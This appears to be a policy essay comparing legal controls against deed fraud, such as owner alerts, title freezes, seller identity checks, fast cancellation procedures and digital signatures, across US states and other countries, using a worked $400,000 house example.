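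The Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) announced a committee to draft the Deed Fraud Act and listed six of the seven options, omitting faster court action. Commissioners held an informal session on the act on June 3 (Uniform Law Commission, *Informal Session Resources*, 2026). They debated it again at their annual meeting in Chicago but had not scheduled it for approval that year (Stradley Ronon, *Uniform Law Commission Approves Four New Acts at Annual Meeting*, 2026). Final approval takes the votes of at least twenty states at an annual meeting, held each July, so the act cannot reach state legislatures in final form before the summer of 2027. Several states have already passed their own laws.

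### Checking who filed and notarised the deed

A known-filer system would do little to protect the $400,000 house, because the settlement agent, not the impostor, files the forged deed, and settlement agents are among the system's trusted regular filers. The system works better against a forger who makes out a deed to an accomplice and sends it directly to the recorder.

Rhode Island's governor signed a version of this system into law on June 10, 2026, according to PRIA (2026), a trade association for the property records industry. From September 2027, municipalities must reject a deed filed remotely and electronically unless it comes from a "trusted submitter" or includes enough documentation to identify the filer. The rule does not apply to deeds filed in person, according to the law firm WBK's *RI Adopts New Rules for Electronically Recording Property Documents*.

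Georgia checks people who file electronically for themselves by collecting a digital copy of their identity document, which a forger can now fake cheaply. Texas goes further in trusting professionals, with a 2025 law that presumes a document is genuine if a lawyer, title company or similar business files it. If Impostor deceives the title company, the forged deed is presumed genuine.

Codes for notarial acts protect against forgery better than stamps do, because the recorder checks the code against a database instead of judging whether a stamp looks real. A forger who invented a notary could not obtain a code, and one who copied a real notary's stamp would also need access to that notary's account. This would block a common method of forgery, but a genuine notary who accepted a fake passport would still issue a valid code. An alert to the notary would not expose that fraud either, and it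 arrives only after someone has filed the deed.

Recorders can flag a deed that looks suspicious, but a forged deed usually looks normal when a title company has prepared it for an honest buyer. Since January 2026, Illinois has required county recorders to have a process for referring suspicious filings to an administrative law judge, who must hold a hearing within 30 days. Some grounds for referral do not depend on the deed's appearance, such as the owner having reported an attempted fraud.

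Rhode Island officials may delay a suspicious document, report it to the police or contact the notary, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Kennedy, Lawson bill to make deed theft a felony becomes law* (2026). In *Opposition to House Bill 2026*, Burrillville town clerk Marti (2026) objected that an early version of the bill defined a suspicious document vaguely and could lead recorders to treat similar filings differently.

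### Telling the owner

An alert can reach the real owner even if every document in the sale is a perfect forgery. Rhode Island's municipalities must offer free alerts by January 2028, but owners have to enrol. In Illinois, an owner can name up to three other people to receive the alert, which could help an elderly owner with a reliable relative.

A recorder could avoid the enrolment problem by writing to the address on the property tax bill, but an impostor might change that address before listing the property. Two members of the Maine commission voted against relying on tax addresses, partly for this reason and partly because municipalities have no legal duty to keep them current. The Virginia advisory group suggested that tax offices record the date of each change of address. A settlement agent who saw that an address had changed a month before the sale could also write to the old address.

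The timing of an alert matters as much as the address it is sent to. Rhode Island's legislature mentions a case in Fairfield, Connecticut, in which a buyer started building a 4,000-square-foot house on land that belonged to a doctor on Long Island. The doctor found out only when someone told him about the construction. An alert when the deed was recorded might have reached him before building began, but the buyer would already have paid.

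HM Land Registry's free Property Alert service, for England and Wales, can warn owners earlier because it emails subscribers about official searches as well as applications to change the register. A buyer's conveyancer usually makes an official search shortly before completion, so an owner who reads the email promptly may be able to stop the sale while the conveyancer still has the money.

An estate agent could act even earlier by writing to the owner before listing the property, as the Maine commission suggested. At $10 a letter, doing this for four million American home sales a year would cost $40 million. That is well below the $130 million to $270 million that title insurers are estimated to pay for fraud and forgery, though the letters would prevent only some of those losses.

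### Freezes, delays and the $400,000 house

A freeze protects an owner who misses the letter, because the recorder refuses the transfer by default. The Uniform Law Commission's version would still allow tax liens, court judgments and other claims that do not need the owner's consent. The owner could lift the freeze in person or through a secure online process.

The Maine commission liked the idea, but five members wanted legislation at once and five preferred to wait for the uniform act because no state had yet tested a statewide freeze.

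In England and Wales, an owner can similarly ask HM Land Registry for a restriction that prevents it from registering a sale or mortgage unless a conveyancer certifies that the person who signed is the owner. This makes a professional responsible for the check, but an impostor with perfect documents might still deceive the conveyancer.

An American freeze would have the same weakness if an owner could lift it by emailing a photograph of a licence. It would be much stronger if the recorder mailed a code to the address on file, or required a security device that the owner had registered when the freeze began.

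Suppose Owner has frozen the title to the $400,000 house. If the settlement agent notices the freeze during the title search, the sale stops before anyone pays. If the agent learns of it only when the recorder rejects the deed, Impostor may already have the money, in which case the freeze has protected Owner but not Buyer or Lender.

A delay has the same limitation. A two-week wait before registration gives Owner time to object, but it protects Buyer only if the payment is delayed too. In the table, Owner objects as soon as they learn of the sale.

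| Control | Recording system | Immediate indefeasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Alert after the deed is on record | Owner keeps the house but has to clear the title. Buyer and Lender lose $400,000. | Buyer keeps the house. Owner loses $400,000, apart from any compensation. |
| Freeze or delay that stops registration after Buyer has paid | Owner keeps the house and a clean record. Buyer and Lender lose $400,000. | Owner keeps the house. Buyer and Lender lose $400,000. |
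| Freeze or delay that stops the sale before payment | Nobody loses the house or the price. | Nobody loses the house or the price. |

Under immediate indefeasibility, a block after payment moves the whole loss from Owner to Buyer and Lender, because Buyer never becomes the registered owner. Buyers and lenders in these systems would have a strong reason to check for a freeze before paying. The same applies to a forged mortgage, where Lender keeps its $300,000 if it sees the freeze before paying out.

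In Germany, after the parties sign the contract, the notary usually has a priority notice entered on the land register, which protects the buyer against later claims. The buyer normally pays only when the notary confirms that this notice and any other conditions are in place. The land registry generally informs the registered owner of such entries, so a real owner has a chance to learn of the sale before the buyer pays.

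A delay doesn't help if Owner is travelling and doesn't see the letter. The settlement agent could treat silence as a refusal and wait for a reply from the address on file. That would stop more impostors, but also delay honest sellers who had moved without updating their tax records.

### Requiring checks on the seller

The Alabama Legislature's *SB292* (2026) requires an estate agent who neither knows nor has met a seller to obtain government identification and ownership records before agreeing to sell the property. The act took effect on October 1, 2026, according to the Alabama Securities Commission. A capable impostor can meet both requirements by faking the identification and getting the ownership records from the county.

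The act also requires settlement agents to validate the seller's identity document and verify the seller's identity. This duty covers unmortgaged property that is vacant or not occupied by its owner, which is the kind impostors prefer. But if Owner lived in the $400,000 house and was away for the winter, this provision would not require the settlement agent to check Impostor.

The act also prohibits remote notarisation of deeds in certain transactions. This prevents an impostor from using a deepfake on a video call with a notary, but impostors more often use fake notaries, so for now the ban may do more to inconvenience owners who live elsewhere than to stop impostors. The ban will be easier to justify if deepfakes start to pass notaries' video checks routinely.

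Maine's legislators rejected a seller-verification bill, though the state's deed fraud commission supported the idea by nine votes to two. The majority wanted both estate agents and settlement agents to verify the seller in every sale, with regulators choosing the methods. The two opponents, who represented the Maine Association of Realtors and the Real Estate Commission, said agents already checked sellers and objected that the proposal did not specify what agents would have to do.

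The majority had good reason to leave out the details, because a method written into a statute may be obsolete before legislators can amend it. *Virginia's New Deed Fraud Prevention Legislation* (Hahn, 2026) describes bills the Virginia General Assembly passed in 2026 that would require settlement agents to carry out checks and all notaries to keep journals. The bills were awaiting the governor's signature when Hahn wrote.

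Countries with civil-law notaries, such as Germany, give these checks to a legally trained public official who must be impartial between buyer and seller. The notary prepares or reviews the contract, identifies the parties (usually in person), and deals with the land registry. A forger would find it harder to invent a notary in Germany, where the registry deals with a small, known profession, than in the United States, which has millions of notaries, most of them not lawyers. An accomplice with an excellent forged passport can still deceive a German notary, so the German system also benefits from notifying the registered owner before payment.

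### Cancelling a forged deed without a full trial

Since September 2025, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1734* has given property owners a cheaper way to challenge a recorded deed. The owner records a sworn statement that they did not make the transfer, and sends copies by registered or certified mail to the seller and buyer named in the deed. Either then has 120 days to record a sworn reply.

If neither replies, the owner can ask a judge for a ruling. There is no filing fee, and the judge can decide from the documents alone, without a hearing or notice to anyone. If the judge finds that the deed transferred nothing, later good-faith buyers and lenders can rely on that ruling.

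This suits a deed that nobody will defend, such as one a "sovereign citizen" filed to harass a judge. It would rarely settle the running example, because Buyer would reply. The 120 days alone take about as long as the three to six months Maine lawyers estimated for a lawsuit, though Owner could save most of the legal fees.

The procedure could also help a forger. Suppose Owner bought the house in 2015 and now lives abroad. An impostor posing as the previous owner swears that the 2015 deed was forged, sends the letter to Owner's old Texas address, and gets no reply. A judge who sees only the papers could rule that the 2015 deed transferred nothing, and the impostor could then sell the house in the previous owner's name. The act allows sanctions for frivolous petitions, but they would not deter someone using a false name. A hearing, or a second letter to the address on the tax bill, would make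 this fraud much harder.

Maine's commission recommended a similar shortcut, also by nine votes to two. A lawyer would follow steps set by statute and then record an affidavit cancelling the forged deed. The two opponents saw little need for it, because owners in the few known cases in York County had apparently cleared their titles by negotiating with the buyers. Another objection is that impostors could fool lawyers into cancelling genuine deeds, just as they can fool them into selling houses.

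Alabama gives the first decision to the Alabama Securities Commission, which can question witnesses under oath and demand documents. If it finds fraud, it can declare the transfer void. Anyone who disagrees has 30 days to appeal to a court, which hears the case afresh. If nobody appeals, a court must enforce the order within 30 days of the owner's request. An investigator with these powers should be harder to deceive than a Texas judge reading uncontested papers, though investigations take time and public money.

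Alabama's act also creates a fund for victims, but the fund pays only property owners, up to a maximum that the commission sets. Buyer appears to be excluded because he never owned the $400,000 house, even though his loss is larger. The fund receives forfeited proceeds and penalties of up to $100,000 per transaction, which the state can collect only if it catches an offender who is able to pay.

### Signatures that only the owner can make

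A digital signature depends on a secret number, called a private key, which the owner keeps on a chip card, phone or other device. The registry holds a matching public key, which it uses to confirm that a transfer was signed with the owner's private key and that nobody has altered the document since. An impostor who can imitate the owner's face and voice still cannot make this signature without the private key.

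This works only if the owner holds the key. In Australian electronic conveyancing, a lawyer or conveyancer generally signs on the client's behalf. The signature proves which firm approved the transfer, but the firm must still check whether its client is the owner.

Issuing and replacing keys is the main difficulty. An owner who loses a card must prove their identity again, and if the issuing office does this by video call, an impostor who could not forge the owner's signature might use a deepfake to obtain the key instead. A registry could refuse to accept a replacement key for a land sale until 30 days after it writes to the owner's existing address.

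Digital signatures are also secure only if nobody can work out a private key from the public one. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies did not name the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell from the statement whether any land registry's signatures are at risk.

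They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the American standards agency. Those standards use different mathematics, and both companies plan to move their systems to them in the first half of 2027. A registry that is choosing a signature system now has good reason to choose one that follows those standards.

Newer digital signature schemes can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack, found with an AI model, that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack did not affect any working system.

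If someone broke the signature scheme that a land registry used, they could sign as any owner with that type of key, and an examiner could not tell the forged signature from a real one. So registries need to be able to replace the scheme quickly. Estonia had to do something similar in 2017, when a flaw in the chips of roughly 750,000 national identity cards led the government to suspend the cards' certificates until holders updated them.

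A registry should also keep its own dated copy of every document it accepts. A forger who broke the signature scheme in 2035 could make a deed that appeared to date from 2026, but the registry would have no record of receiving it that year. A letter to the owner before payment would provide separate protection because it does not depend on the signature.

### Costs to honest sellers, heirs and people without standard identification

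A compulsory delay could cost more than the fraud it prevents. At 5% interest, holding $400,000 for two weeks in an account that pays nothing costs about $770. If all four million homes sold in America each year went for that price, the total would be about $3 billion a year, more than ten times the upper estimate of what title insurers pay for fraud and forgery. A seller who needs the money to buy another house or avoid foreclosure could lose much more than the interest.

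Starting the waiting period when the property is listed would avoid most of this delay, because finding a buyer and arranging a mortgage usually takes more than two weeks anyway. Only unusually quick sales would be held up, including the rushed cash sales that impostors favour.

An optional freeze doesn't delay owners who don't choose one, but it can obstruct heirs, who won't have the dead owner's password or security device. A probate court could authorise them to lift the freeze, but the recorder would need to confirm the order directly with the court, because an impostor could forge court papers too. Families who never went through probate have a harder problem. If the record still names a grandparent, an alert may go to someone long dead, and the relatives living in the house may have no authority to request a freeze.

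Identity checks can also exclude genuine owners who cannot complete the approved procedure. In *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, Oommen and Sharma (2026) analysed 219 Reddit posts and interviewed 16 blind or low-vision people about proving their identity for American government services. Taking a selfie, following instructions for a live face scan and photographing a document can be difficult for them, so some rely on others for help.

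The study is too small to show how common these problems are, and it did not examine land sales. But homeowners who need help are at particular risk, because the helper may want the house. The Uniform Law Commission's study committee noted that relatives sometimes take out mortgages on a victim's property. A relative who has the owner's phone and password could also lift a freeze or use the owner's digital signature.

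Requiring everyone to appear in person would create other barriers. Oommen and Sharma cite research showing that in 35 states, more than 10% of older people would have to travel over 45 miles to their nearest Social Security office. About eight million older Americans have a medical condition or disability that makes travel difficult. County land offices may be closer, but an owner who lives in another state might have to travel much farther.

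A recorder could let someone without standard identification sell after a longer wait. The recorder could write to the address that had been on file for years, require a reply from there, and allow an extra month for anyone else to object. An honest seller would lose some time but could still sell, while an impostor would have to intercept the letter and hope that the owner heard nothing for another month. This would be safer than accepting more kinds of evidence, such as a witness who knows the owner, because an impostor might be able to fake that evidence too.
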